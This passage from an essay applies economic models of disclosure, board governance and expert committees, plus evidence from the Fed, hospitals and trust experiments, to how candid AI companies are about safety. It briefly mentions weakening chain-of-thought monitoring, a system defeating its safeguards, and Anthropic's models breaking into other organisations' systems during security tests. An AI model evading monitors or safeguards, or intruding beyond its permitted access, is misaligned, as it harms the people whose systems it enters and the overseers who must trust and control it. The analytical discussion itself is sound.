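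Partial requirements can also increase concealment. At q = 0.5, about 21% of all developers withhold a bad result. At q = 0.8, the figure rises to about 25% because more developers have results to hide, even though each is more willing to publish. More testing always produces more disclosure in this example, but concealment becomes rare only when nearly everyone tests, falling to 9% at q = 0.99.

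Dye's model assumes that whether a company has evidence is a matter of chance, but an AI company chooses which tests to run. A company that expects an embarrassing result can skip the test and then truthfully say it has no evidence. Companies also have innocent reasons for not testing, as OpenAI did with sycophancy. An outsider who noticed that OpenAI had published nothing about sycophancy could not have known whether it had a bad result or no result.

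Inconclusive tests have much the same effect as missing ones. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes a seller whose test is occasionally inconclusive. The seller announces high quality and stays silent about low quality, and buyers cannot tell whether silence means low quality or an inconclusive test. AI developers have plenty of opportunity to hide bad safety results in the same way. If a company can rely less and less on reading its models' reasoning, as OpenAI's chief scientist reported, more of its results will be genuinely inconclusive, and a bad result will be easier to pass off as unclear.

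Firms with a legal duty to publish still have some choice about whether to do so. Dye (2013), in *Voluntary Disclosure and the Duty to Disclose*, assumes that they weigh the costs and benefits of complying, including the penalty if they are caught withholding information.

Disclosure can also harm a developer by helping rivals or attackers. Smith's lecture models this case too, with quality again spread evenly from 0 to 1 and publishing costing an amount c. An indifferent developer of quality T gets T − c by publishing and T/2, the average quality of the silent group, by staying silent. These are equal when T = 2c, so at a cost of 0.1 the worst fifth of developers stay silent. The others pay to distinguish themselves, but disclosure doesn't raise the average price across all developers. Firms would therefore be better off on average if they could all commit to silence, though the public might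 not be.

Disclosing good news about capability may harm an AI company. Smith describes work by Wagenhofer on a firm that faces an outside party, such as a possible competitor, who is more likely to take a harmful step if the firm looks strong. In some equilibria the firm discloses only moderate results, hiding weak ones from investors and strong ones from the outside party. A developer with an unusually powerful system might likewise stay silent about it to avoid attracting regulators.

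Managers often volunteer bad news, and they do so more than these models can explain, according to an analysis of company forecasts that Smith cites. The models assume that managers care only about the short-term share price, but a manager may also want a reputation for frankness or fear a lawsuit over late disclosure. The chief scientist's account of OpenAI's weakening safety method doesn't fit a theory in which companies publish only results above a threshold, unless outsiders had already assumed something worse.

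### Statements that nobody can check

Many public statements about AI risk are cheap talk, meaning that the speaker faces no direct penalty for making them and listeners can't check them. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows how much a listener can learn from such statements when the speaker and listener want somewhat different things.

If a speaker always wants more of the same response, whatever the facts, the listener learns nothing useful from what the speaker says. Smith proves this in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 9*. If one message got a better response than another, every speaker would send it regardless of the facts, so the listener would stop responding to it. The same reasoning applies to a developer that wants as few restrictions as possible however dangerous its system turns out to be, so listeners would disregard its assurances even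 when they are true.

Crawford and Sobel's more interesting case is a speaker who partly agrees with the listener. Suppose the speaker is a developer, the listener is a regulator, and the safety of the developer's system is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The regulator wants to give the developer freedom equal to the system's safety, so a system at 0.5 should get 0.5. The developer wants slightly more, by an amount b that everyone knows. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between the freedom granted and the freedom it wanted.

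The regulator cannot rely on exact figures from the developer. If it believed them, a developer with b = 0.1 would add 0.1 to every figure. The regulator would learn to subtract 0.1, and the developer would then add more.

Coarse messages can still be credible. At b = 0.1 the developer can use two, such as "worrying" and "fine". "Worrying" covers safety from 0 to 0.3, and the regulator responds with the average, 0.15. "Fine" covers everything from 0.3 to 1, and the regulator responds with 0.65. A developer whose system is at exactly 0.3 would like a response of 0.4, which is halfway between the two, so it has no preference between the messages. Below 0.3 the developer does better with "worrying", and above 0.3 with "fine", so it never gains by lying.

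The same reasoning limits the number of messages. Each range has to be longer than the one before it by 4b, or developers near the boundary would exaggerate. With N messages the extra lengths add up to 2N(N − 1)b, which must be less than the total length of 1. At b = 0.1, three messages would need 1.2, so at most two are possible. At b = 0.01, up to seven are possible. From b = 0.25 upwards even two are impossible, so the regulator learns nothing from what the developer says.

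The reassuring message, "fine", is vaguer because it covers more than twice the range of "worrying", so a regulator who hears it can rule out only the worst cases. Similarly, an AI company that describes a risk as "low" without giving a figure may be sincere and still tell its listeners very little. Asking for more precise language won't help if nobody can check it. Listeners can learn more only if the two sides' interests become more closely aligned or part of the statement can be checked.

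An executive who expects to suffer in a catastrophe along with everyone else has a smaller bias b than one who only wants sales, and so can credibly disclose more. But the regulator has to know b, and people disagree widely about what AI executives want. Some think an executive who warns of extinction is understating the danger because he has a product to sell, while others think he is exaggerating the product's power to market it. They can't both be correcting for the bias properly, because they disagree about its direction.

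AI companies also speak to several audiences at once, which can make their statements more credible. Smith's lecture describes a model by Gigler in which a firm knows how strong demand is and must raise money from investors while competing with a rival. The firm wants investors to think demand is high and the rival to think it is low, so neither would believe a private message. A public message can be informative because claiming high demand attracts investors but also encourages the rival to produce more. Similarly, a developer that describes its systems as powerful in a share prospectus may impress investors but alarm legislators, so it has less room to exaggerate than it would in separate private meetings.

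In work by Battaglini that Smith summarises, a listener can often learn the whole truth by comparing the accounts of two or more informed people. A board could try this by questioning the head of safety and the head of products separately. The result is fragile, though, and would fail if the two agreed on a story beforehand.

Most statements by executives fall between cheap talk, where lying carries no penalty, and disclosure models in which the speaker cannot lie. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* covers the cases in between, where a speaker can lie but faces a penalty for it. A false remark in an interview carries little penalty, while a false statement in a prospectus can lead to a lawsuit.

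### A tough board may hear less

*A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2007) shows why directors might not be in a better position than the public, even though they can question a chief executive in private and dismiss one who misleads them. A board both advises and monitors the chief executive. He wants the advice, which improves when the board knows more, but a better-informed board also interferes more, and he values being in control.

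In an earlier version of the paper (Adams and Ferreira, 2005), shareholders first choose how independent the board will be, meaning how willing it is to act against the chief executive's wishes. The chief executive then learns which set of projects deserves attention and decides whether to tell the directors, who cannot investigate properly without that information. The directors then decide how hard to monitor, which determines their chance of taking over the decision. If they don't take it over, they can only advise. The chief executive tells the board what he knows if its independence is at or below a certain threshold, and otherwise tells it nothing.

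An example with invented numbers shows how the threshold arises. Suppose a chief executive values good advice at 1 and keeping control at 5. With a mildly independent board, sharing information gets him the advice but raises the chance that the directors overrule him from 10% to 25%. He shares it, because the expected loss of 0.75 is smaller than the value of the advice. With a board twice as independent, sharing raises the chance from 20% to 50%, so his expected loss grows to 1.5 and he stays silent.

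Shareholders who foresee this may choose a friendlier board so that the chief executive will tell it more. If his information is not worth the loss of oversight, they will do better with a tough board, even though he will tell it nothing. In a later model, from CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Biased Boards* (2024), shareholders typically combine a friendly board with a generous grant of shares. The shares make the chief executive less keen to expand the firm for its own sake, which brings his interests closer to theirs.

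For an AI company, this implies that the chief executive has reason to say little to a board that might stop the release of a frontier model. Replacing insiders on the board with sceptical outsiders could make directors more willing to intervene but less informed about when to do so.

But it does not follow that AI companies should have friendly boards. Adams and Ferreira judge a board by what it does for shareholders, while much of the harm from a dangerous system would fall on other people. A friendly board that learns everything and never objects does nothing to protect them. The argument also depends on how much the chief executive controls what the board learns. Adams and Ferreira allow for some chance that the board gets the information it needs by other means. An audit department that reports directly to the directors raises that chance, as does a channel for staff to raise concerns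 with the board. With such sources, the company can have a tough board without losing as much information.

Adams and Ferreira rule out punishing a chief executive who withholds information, because busy directors may not know what to ask for and because he might really have had nothing to report. The same uncertainty about whether there is anything to report protects silent firms in Dye's model, and the remedy is the same. If the board orders a particular safety test and sets a date for the result, the chief executive can no longer claim that he has nothing to report.

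Adams and Ferreira also consider separating the board's advisory and supervisory roles, roughly as companies in some European countries do with one board to manage and another to supervise. The chief executive can then speak freely to advisers who cannot overrule him. An AI company could copy this with a technical panel that advises on safety but has no vote on releases. However, he will speak freely only if the panel keeps what it hears from the voting directors, who most need to know about a failing safeguard.

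### Experts who close ranks

The people who decide on a release may also disagree among themselves. Visser and Swank (2007) explain in *On Committees of Experts* why outsiders seldom hear about these disagreements. The experts in their model care about making the right decision and about looking competent.

Visser and Swank (2005), in an earlier version of the paper, begin with two members who must decide whether to go ahead with a project. A competent member can always tell whether conditions are good, an incompetent one does no better than a coin toss, and neither member knows whether he is competent. So two competent members always agree, while any other pair agrees half the time. If the public initially gives each member a 50% chance of being competent, then by Bayes' rule that figure rises to 60% when it learns that they agreed and falls to 33% when it learns that they disagreed.

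So both members lose by revealing a disagreement, even the one who turns out to be right, as long as the public can't see who that was. They argue in private and then defend the decision together. *How committees of experts interact with the outside world* (Swank, Swank and Visser, 2007) shows that the same thing happens when the public later learns the truth. After hearing each other's views, the members can all work out which is most likely to be correct, and each wants the public to think he held it from the start. Swank and colleagues found suggestive support for this united front in the records of the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee.

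Concern for reputation can also distort the decision. Visser and Swank assume that the project initially looks unattractive, so the committee should approve it only if both members see good conditions. The public therefore infers from an approval that the members agreed, and each member's reputation rises to 60%. After a rejection, which may mean that they disagreed, reputations fall to about 45%. Members who care enough about looking competent will approve a project they should reject, and those who care most will also exaggerate the good news to their colleagues.

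A company that releases models only with every expert's approval would have this problem, since each launch would show that the experts agreed. But at many AI companies, launching is probably the default and stopping requires agreement, so a halt makes the experts look good. Visser and Swank's argument therefore gives no general reason to expect reckless launches, and pressure to launch is more likely to come from money and competition. It does give a reason to expect the experts to present a united front whether the company launches or halts.

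Forcing a committee to meet in public may not help. Swank and colleagues argue that members would settle the matter in a private meeting beforehand and then show agreement in public. If an AI company had to publish the minutes of its safety committee, members could have the real argument by phone. *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation* finds that openness can limit the influence of biased committee members, but that the committee also loses some of what the other members know.

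When the theory is applied to AI, its weakest assumption is that competent people always agree. Nobody yet has a reliable way to tell who is right about the long-term risk, and able researchers give very different estimates. A listener who understands this has little reason to think less of a safety team whose members disagree. Executives could make dissent less damaging to reputations by saying in advance that they expect their experts to disagree and will publish the range of opinion. Reputation also depends on the audience. A researcher who hopes to work for an independent safety organisation may gain standing there by publicly disagreeing with an employer, which would make the united front less stable than in the theory.

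### When knowing more makes a race more dangerous

The models discussed so far mostly concern one company and its listeners, but a company's rivals are listening too. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first very powerful AI, which it assumes would be decisive. It finds that information about capabilities can make the race more dangerous.

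Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. When μ is high, capability matters more to winning than cutting corners on safety. The winner's safety level is also its chance of avoiding disaster, so a winner with a safety of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing one. The model also includes enmity, which ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind who succeeds, to 1, where it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

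Armstrong and colleagues compare three situations. If no team knows any capability, even its own, cutting safety slightly raises a team's chance of winning but definitely raises the danger. If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take risks to catch up, and disaster is most likely when all the teams are weak. If every team knows all the teams' capabilities, the leader sets its safety according to its lead over the runner-up, keeping less when the lead is smaller. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.3, for example, the leader sets its safety at 0.3, just low enough that the runner-up gains nothing by cutting further.

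For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Enmity | Maximum capability (μ) | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Complete ignorance is safest in every row, but companies that sell their systems and publish test scores can hardly maintain it. The more practical comparison is between the last two columns. Sharing capabilities raises the danger from 33% to 42% when enmity is high and skill matters a good deal (bottom row), but lowers it from 56% to 42% when enmity is low and skill matters less (middle row). Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest encouraging teams to share in some conditions and to keep their knowledge secret in others.

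The argument is about information on how close a company is to winning. A company could keep that private and still be frank about the faults in its safety methods. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the teams already know exactly how much danger each cut in safety adds, so they have nothing to learn from one another about it. Real developers are often unsure, and several may rely on the same flawed method without realising how dangerous it is. If one developer tells the others about the flaw, it corrects a mistake that teams in the model can't make, and may lead them all to slow down. The two kinds of information overlap, because a detailed account of how a system defeated its safeguards also shows how capable it is.

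The modelled race is also simpler than the real one. It has a single finish, after which nothing the losers do matters, and the teams can't make agreements. Real companies can sign contracts, merge or accept common rules, all of which require some knowledge of each other. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can hinder building trust. In their model, less enmity always means less danger, so a disclosure that intensifies the race for a while could still make it safer if it helped the rivals trust each other.

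## Evidence from central banks and hospitals

The united-front model predicts that experts will argue less openly when outsiders can see them. An accident at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, let researchers test this on people making major decisions.

The Fed's Federal Open Market Committee sets American interest rates. Seven governors in Washington and twelve presidents of regional banks speak at its meetings, but only twelve of the nineteen vote. The staff had taped the meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes, and members believed the tapes were then erased. In October 1993, while Congress was pressing the Fed to be more open, most members discovered that the staff had typed up the recordings and kept the transcripts. The Fed soon agreed to publish the old transcripts five years after each meeting, and later extended the policy to transcripts of new meetings.

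Alan Greenspan, who chaired the committee, had argued against publication. He told Congress that members could not work effectively if they had to worry about half-formed ideas becoming public, and that the record would become "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

Because the old transcripts survived, researchers can compare what members said when they thought their words were private with what they said once they knew the public would eventually read them. The move to publish came from outside the committee and surprised most members, so it did not result from an earlier decision by the committee to behave differently.

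### Less disagreement aloud

Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, studied the Fed's interest-rate meetings from 1989 to 1997. At each meeting, Greenspan proposed a rate, the others gave their views, and the committee voted. Meade and Stasavage recorded who disagreed with the proposal aloud. Allowing for the state of the economy and the Fed's own inflation forecasts, they found that members were less likely to voice disagreement after 1993.

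Meade and Stasavage found that the change had no effect on official votes, which the Fed published both before and after it. If members had come to agree with Greenspan, dissenting votes should have become rarer too. Meade and Stasavage also found that members became less likely to speak against a proposal and then vote for it.

Open disagreement was never very common. Meade (2005) found in *The FOMC* that over the same years voting members disagreed aloud with Greenspan's proposed rate 11.8% of the time and non-voting members 19.3% of the time, while only 7.5% of official votes were dissents. (She first reported 28% and 34%, but corrected the figures after two other economists alerted her to an error.) Gardner and Woolley (2017) object in *Enhancing the Fed's transparency didn't hurt its deliberations* that the later fall was small, and might have happened because new members had moderate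 views or because Greenspan worked harder to build agreement.

In *Disagreement, Regional Representation, and Federal Reserve Transcript Publication*, Meade (2007) found that the effect did not shrink when she accounted for regional differences. In *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making*, Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello (2026) also found support for it in a longer run of data, covering 347 meetings between 1970 and 2008. Before the change, governors' recommendations differed from the chair's 29% of the time. Afterwards the rate fell by about ten percentage points, or about a third, allowing for economic conditions. It fell much less among the regional presidents. A simple comparison of before and after can't rule out other causes.

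### More preparation and less argument

In *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2017) looked for both a benefit and a cost of transparency. A member whose words will be public has a reason to prepare more, which they call discipline, and a reason to avoid standing out, which they call conformity. They used a computer to sort the words in the transcripts into forty topics, based on which words tend to appear together, and also counted statements, questions and numbers.

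The study examined two parts of each meeting separately. In the first, members reported on the economy after weeks of preparation, and Greenspan said little. In the second, he set out the policy he wanted and the others responded, largely without scripts.

A simple before-and-after comparison is risky here too, because the economy changed during the 1990s and the Fed began lightly editing the transcripts, which may have removed short interjections. So Hansen and colleagues also compared newer members with veterans at the same meetings. Newcomers have less established reputations, so they should react more strongly if publicity affects members through concern for their reputations. The last two columns below give the estimated extra change for a newcomer compared with a colleague who had twenty more years at the Fed. All figures are percentages of the average before November 1993.

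| | All members, economy | All members, policy | Newcomers' extra change, economy | Newcomers' extra change, policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statements made | No clear change | −16% | No clear change | −34% |
| Questions asked | No clear change | −29% | No clear change | −52% |
| Numbers spoken | +53% | +45% | +48% | +78% |

Newcomers also raised a wider range of topics than veterans when discussing the economy, which suggests that they had gathered more information beforehand. When the discussion turned to policy, they kept to a narrower range of topics and used less language associated with dissent.

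Some of these results are firmer than others. As a test, Hansen and colleagues looked for the same pattern as if the change had happened in October 1990, and found almost nothing statistically significant. But the estimated jump in newcomers' use of numbers when discussing the economy was 47% at the fake date, nearly as large as at the real one, though too imprecise to distinguish from zero. They attribute this to noise and may be right, but it weakens the best single piece of evidence for extra preparation. The effect on dissenting language was only 3.5%, and it lost statistical significance when they used seventy topics or Meade and Stasavage's hand-coded record of who disagreed. The fall in questions and statements is therefore more convincing evidence of conformity.

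Both teams conclude that publicity made members less willing to challenge the chairman. Their findings are not independent, since they studied the same event in the same years, and Hansen and colleagues built their measure of dissent partly from Meade's data. Unlike Hansen and colleagues, Meade and Stasavage measured only the harm from publicity.

Gardner and Woolley found no harm to deliberation, but they measured reasoning rather than conformity. The share of sentences containing words associated with reasoning rose from 14.3% before 1993 to 18.6% afterwards. Most of the rise dated from Greenspan's arrival in 1987, and after they allowed for leadership and other factors, publishing the transcripts had no significant effect either way. This result is compatible with more conformity, because a member can give good reasons for agreeing with the chairman.

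### Whether the committee decided better

To judge the net effect, Hansen and colleagues measured influence much as a search engine ranks web pages. A member scores highly if colleagues, especially influential ones, later take up topics the member raised. After 1993, newcomers gained influence relative to veterans, including over what Greenspan talked about at the next meeting. Hansen and colleagues infer that the benefit of better preparation was at least as large as the loss from conformity. However, the score tracks only which subjects people discussed, so it doesn't measure whether anyone was right about them. Hansen and colleagues accept that their findings do not prove that monetary policy improved.

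Iaryczower and colleagues tried to estimate how often members were right, using a statistical model to infer from economic forecasts and the pattern of recommendations whether the economy needed higher or lower rates at each meeting. Publicity made a correct recommendation more likely in recessions, less likely in booms, and somewhat more likely overall. In the model, the main reason is that members hid their personal leanings towards high or low rates in order to look competent and unbiased, which made them less frank but improved their advice. These results depend heavily on the model, since nobody can observe what the right interest rate would have been.

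They also found that the regional presidents became more responsive to unemployment in their own districts when their discussions were made public. The presidents may have been speaking partly to audiences at home.

Taken together, the studies make it likely that the Fed lost some open disagreement. The gain in preparation is plausible but harder to establish.

### A release meeting on the record

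The Bank of England has tried to be more open while keeping its deliberations candid. In *Warsh Review*, Schonhardt-Bailey describes a report for the Bank by Kevin Warsh, a former Fed governor, on how to reconcile demands for openness with genuine deliberation. The Bank's committee argued freely on the first day of its meetings and read out prepared statements on the second. In 2015 it committed to publishing transcripts of only the second day, with an eight-year delay.

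An AI company could copy this practice when it decides whether to release a model. The debate would stay private, but each participant would then sign a short statement explaining their view. Outsiders who read the statements would learn whether the head of safety had doubts.

It would probably help to collect those views before the chief executive speaks. At the Fed, newcomers went quiet in the part of the meeting that Greenspan opened with his own proposal. That part was also less scripted, so the studies can't show which of the two made them quiet. But according to the University of Texas' *How the Fed makes decisions* (2025), the chair's preferred change in rates passes almost one-for-one into the decision, while other members' preferences have only a weak effect. A chief executive who can dismiss the other people in the room probably has at least as much influence. Silence from newcomers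 also matters more at an AI company, where fairly junior researchers often ran the tests under discussion.

The five-year delay is much harder to copy. ChatGPT did not exist five years before December 2026, and a record of a release decision from that long ago would interest historians but not help anyone judge a current model. A record released after six months would be useful, but most participants would still work for the same boss, and the pressure to conform would presumably be stronger than any the Fed studies measured.

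The Fed also has no competitor in setting American interest rates, so no rival could use its transcripts to overtake it. An AI company would have to cut technical secrets from anything it published, but it could show the full record to a third-party auditor within weeks and publish an edited version later. The Fed releases nearly everything its members said, but a company that edits its own record can easily slip into selective disclosure, so the auditor would need to compare the edited version with the full record.

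The formal models also predict that members will settle matters privately before meetings. Federal law discourages the whole Fed committee from doing this informally, but no such law applies to AI companies. Even at the Fed, Laurence Meyer, a former governor, recalled that Greenspan used to visit the governors one by one in the week before a meeting to explain which way he was leaning. These visits probably don't explain Hansen and colleagues' main results, which grew stronger when they left the governors out.

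### The duty to tell patients

The Fed's members had to reveal disagreements. Hospitals have tried telling patients when they have harmed them, which most organisations find harder than revealing disagreements.

Francis's inquiry into the Stafford hospital recommended a statutory duty of candour for both healthcare organisations and individual clinicians. The government applied it only to organisations and left doctors and nurses subject to their professional rules. The duty has applied to hospital trusts in England since November 2014 and to other registered care providers since April 2015. It takes effect when an unintended or unexpected incident in someone's care causes death or significant harm. The provider must tell the patient or family in person as soon as reasonably practicable, give a true account of what it knows, explain what further enquiries it will make, and apologise. It must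 then put all this in writing. Under English law an apology is not by itself an admission of negligence, which removes one common reason for withholding it.

Enforcement has been light. In 2020 the Care Quality Commission, which inspects English hospitals, brought its first prosecution under the duty, against a trust in Plymouth that had failed to explain and apologise properly after a 91-year-old woman died following an endoscopy. The court fined the trust £1,600, plus costs. In 2024 the health department asked for evidence on how the duty was working, and only a minority of respondents thought that providers complied with it correctly. People with a grievance are more likely to respond, so the replies are a poor measure of how often hospitals comply. But they suggest that a clear legal duty had not produced reliable candour after ten years.

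Part of the difficulty is that the provider's own staff judge whether an incident was serious enough to count. An AI company under a similar duty would have even more room for judgement, since nobody has settled what counts as significant harm from a chatbot conversation.

### Apologies and lawsuits

Hospital lawyers traditionally advised doctors to admit nothing. They had a reasonable argument, because many injured patients never sue, and some of those never learn that anyone made a mistake. Telling them could lead them to sue.

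In 2001, the University of Michigan's hospitals began a programme of investigating injuries, telling patients what they found, and offering an apology and compensation where the care had been poor. Where they judged the care reasonable, they explained why and defended any lawsuit. *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program* (Kachalia et al., 2010) compared the years before the programme with those after its full introduction. New claims fell 36%, from 7.03 to 4.52 a month for every 100,000 patient encounters. Lawsuits fell 65%, from 2.13 to 0.75, and the hospitals spent less on compensation and lawyers.

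The study by Kachalia and colleagues had no comparison group, and malpractice claims were falling across Michigan in its later years. The university also employed its doctors and insured itself, so it could make an offer without first persuading an outside insurer.

A later study, *Effects of a Communication-and-Resolution Program on Hospitals' Malpractice Claims and Costs* (Kachalia et al., 2018), added the missing comparison. It compared trends at four Massachusetts hospitals that adopted a similar programme with trends at similar hospitals that had not. The trends in new claims and in legal defence costs each improved at some of the four, while other outcomes did not clearly change. None of the four did worse. The large fall in Michigan was therefore probably due in part to local conditions or to the statewide decline. It is more certain that candour did not bring the flood of claims that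 lawyers feared.

This is somewhat encouraging for an AI company whose lawyers advise silence. But the hospitals paid people as well as telling them the truth, so the studies can't separate the effect of frankness from the effect of money. A company that published an apology and offered no money might just give plaintiffs evidence. A hospital also deals with one injured patient at a time and can roughly estimate what the injury will cost. A fault in a widely used AI model could affect millions of people at once, and the company couldn't in practice admit it to one of them without admitting it to all of them.

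The comparison with hospitals works best where an AI company has already harmed someone it can identify. When Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' systems during security tests, the company knew of specific victims it could inform, and it could have followed the English procedure almost word for word. The comparison works much less well when a safety method is gradually failing, because there is no injured person to inform. An AI company would then need something other than injury to trigger disclosure, such as a failed test.

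Hospitals also have an inspector with legal powers, and medical records that clinicians must keep whether or not anything goes wrong. Without similar arrangements for AI companies, an outsider would struggle to discover that one had failed to report an incident. Hospitals are also not racing one another, so a hospital that admits a surgical error gives no advantage to a rival.

### Extending the duty to public officials

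Britain is close to applying a duty of candour beyond medicine. The Public Office (Accountability) Bill, usually called the Hillsborough Law, is named after the football stadium where a crush in 1989 killed 97 Liverpool supporters. The police covered up their mistakes and blamed the crowd. *British lawmakers approve Hillsborough Law to stop official cover-ups after tragedies* (Lawless, 2026) reports that the House of Commons passed the bill unanimously on 14 July. It would oblige officials to tell the truth about public tragedies whatever the effect on their reputation. Civil Service World's *Duty of candour* (2026) describes the standard as one of "transparency and frankness".

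The House of Lords was expected to approve the bill within weeks, but the bill had not become law by early December. In late October, PoliticsHome's opinion article *The Hillsborough Law is not being scrutinsed enough* (2026) still argued that it had received too little scrutiny. One remaining dispute is over whom the bill should cover. According to ExecProsec's campaign page *Include all lawmakers under the Hillsborough Law*, the bill would make it an offence for ministers, police and civil servants to mislead the public but exempts members of Parliament, and a vote on ending the exemption is due on 7 December.

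The bill applies to public officials, not AI developers, and its effects won't be measurable for years, but its treatment of secrets is relevant to AI companies. The government delayed the bill while it argued over whether the duty of candour should apply to the intelligence services. After pressure from bereaved families, it agreed that the duty would apply, with a "secure process" for information that could affect national security. If the intelligence services can owe a duty of candour on those terms, an AI company could too, even if it holds dangerous technical information.

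## Experiments on how people react to admitted doubt and weakness

Candour did not lead to a surge of lawsuits against hospitals, but executives may also fear that people who hear them admit doubt will stop believing them. Psychologists test whether this happens by giving similar groups the same message, with or without an admission of doubt, and comparing their answers. Most of these experiments use official statistics or science news, and the results depend on what kind of doubt the speakers admit and how precisely they state it.

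### A range or a vague caveat

*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments with 4,249 people and another on the BBC News website. In one of them, 1,122 people read a short text about British unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only a figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. Some also saw a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. Instead of a range, others read that the figure was uncertain and "could be somewhat higher or lower". Everyone then rated how much they trusted the number and the people who produced it.

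The range reduced trust very little, while the vague sentence reduced it a good deal. The table pools the four online experiments and compares each group with readers who saw no caveat. Differences are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's ratings spread. Researchers usually call an effect of 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.

| | Trust in the number | Trust in the source |
|---|---|---|
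| Numerical range | −0.15 | −0.03 |
| Vague verbal caveat | −0.55 | −0.21 |

An effect of −0.55 means that roughly seven in ten readers who saw no caveat trusted the number more than the average reader of the vague caveat did. The effect of −0.03 is too small to distinguish from zero.

The BBC experiment used a real story on a live site. In October 2019 readers saw one of three versions, chosen at random, which said that unemployment had risen to 3.9%, to "an estimated 3.9%", or to an estimated 3.9% with a range of 3.7% to 4.1%. Among the 1,531 who answered questions afterwards, those who saw the range thought the figure slightly less certain, but they trusted it and the statisticians as much as the others did. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues found much the same with Covid-19 figures in a survey of 10,519 people, reported in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on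 public trust* (2023). A range may have slightly lowered trust in the number, but it did not affect trust in the source.

In an experiment on immigration figures, people who disliked immigration trusted the number less to begin with, but the caveats affected them no differently from anyone else.

Readers hardly noticed the word "estimated", so an executive who relies on it communicates almost no doubt. When van der Bles and colleagues doubled or halved the range around a figure, readers thought the figure about equally uncertain, perhaps because they had nothing to compare the range with. An AI company that publishes a very wide range may therefore keep its readers' trust without making them understand how little it knows.

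Averages also hide opposite reactions. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes older research in which people read estimates of environmental health risks given as ranges. Across the studies, 25% to 49% of people took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8% to 20% took it as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence.

OpenAI's chief scientist gave no figures when he called the company's ability to rely on its models' written reasoning "progressively diminishing". He would probably have lost less trust and told readers more if he had written, to use invented numbers, that monitors caught between 70% and 85% of planted faults this year and over 90% last year. But he was doubting the method that produces the evidence, and van der Bles and colleagues tested only doubt about a number. They left people's reactions to doubts about the underlying evidence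 for later research.

### When experts disagree

Uncertainty about a quantity is different from disagreement among experts. Suppose a developer says its filter stops between 92% and 97% of dangerous requests. Everyone at the company can accept that range, which is wide only because the test was small. But suppose the head of safety thinks the test requests were too easy and the head of product thinks they were realistic. A bigger test of the same kind would narrow the range but wouldn't settle their argument.

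*A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (Gustafson and Rice, 2020) covers 68 experiments from 48 publications, with 38,947 participants. It examines how expressing uncertainty affected whether people believed a message, found it credible or intended to follow its advice. Giving ranges or probabilities either helped or made no difference. Reporting disagreement never helped, and 17 of the 48 publications found that it did harm. Admitting a gap in knowledge had mixed effects.

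One of the favourable results was that people trusted scientists more when an estimate of earthquake risk came with an explanation of its limitations. Earthquakes are more like an AI catastrophe than unemployment is.

Gustafson and Rice mostly counted results without measuring their size, and many of the samples were very small. In *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication*, Guo, Liu and Chen (2025) combined the effect sizes from 43 articles and found a less dramatic contrast, with only small effects. Disagreement lowered people's attitudes to the claim by 0.12 standard deviations and uncertainty about measurements by 0.15, but neither had a clear effect on credibility. Admitting the limits of knowledge raised credibility by 0.09 standard deviations. The 0.15 figure is weak evidence against publishing a range, because it comes from only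 three results and the category includes some vague wording as well as ranges.

Disagreement may lower people's belief in a claim for a good reason, since it shows that some experts reject the claim. Gustafson and Rice count any fall in belief as a negative effect, whether or not the message deserved to be believed. But if a legislator becomes less sure that a model is safe after learning that half the safety team has doubts, the legislator has understood the message and reacted sensibly, even if the company dislikes the reaction.

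Visser and Swank's model predicts that experts present a united front because disagreement makes them look less competent. Guo and colleagues' results suggest that disagreement makes people doubt the claim more than the speakers, though their studies asked about scientists in general, not a particular committee. A united front can also backfire. In an experiment by Aklin and Urpelainen that Gustafson and Rice describe, people read that 60%, 80% or 98% of experts agreed on an environmental policy. Higher agreement raised support among people who trusted scientists but lowered it among those who didn't, possibly because they suspected collusion. A legislator who already distrusts AI companies might react the same way to a claim that everyone at the company agreed to a release.

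Reactions also depend on the topic. Gustafson and Rice (2019), in *The effects of uncertainty frames in three science communication topics*, tested 2,247 Americans and found some harm from disagreement about climate change, but none from disagreement about labels on genetically modified food or hazards from machinery.

### Leaders who share criticism of themselves

Leaders need their staff to speak up as well as to believe them. Coutifaris and Grant (2022), in *Taking Your Team Behind the Curtain*, studied psychological safety, the sense that people on a team can raise problems or admit mistakes without punishment. They compared leaders who ask for criticism with leaders who openly discuss criticism they have already received.

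Chief executives who asked for criticism or shared criticism they had received tended to have top management teams that board members rated higher for psychological safety. This could mean that executives find it easier to be open when their team already feels safe, so Coutifaris and Grant also ran a field experiment in which they randomly assigned leaders to ask for criticism or to share it. A year later, only sharing had improved psychological safety.

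Grant explains the difference in Big Think's *Share Your Flaws to Spike Psychological Safety*. When a leader asks for criticism, staff don't know whether the request is sincere, so many stay silent. Leaders who criticise themselves aloud go further, for example by sharing the board's appraisal of them. Asking for criticism is what the formal models call cheap talk, whereas repeating real criticism has a downside for the speaker.

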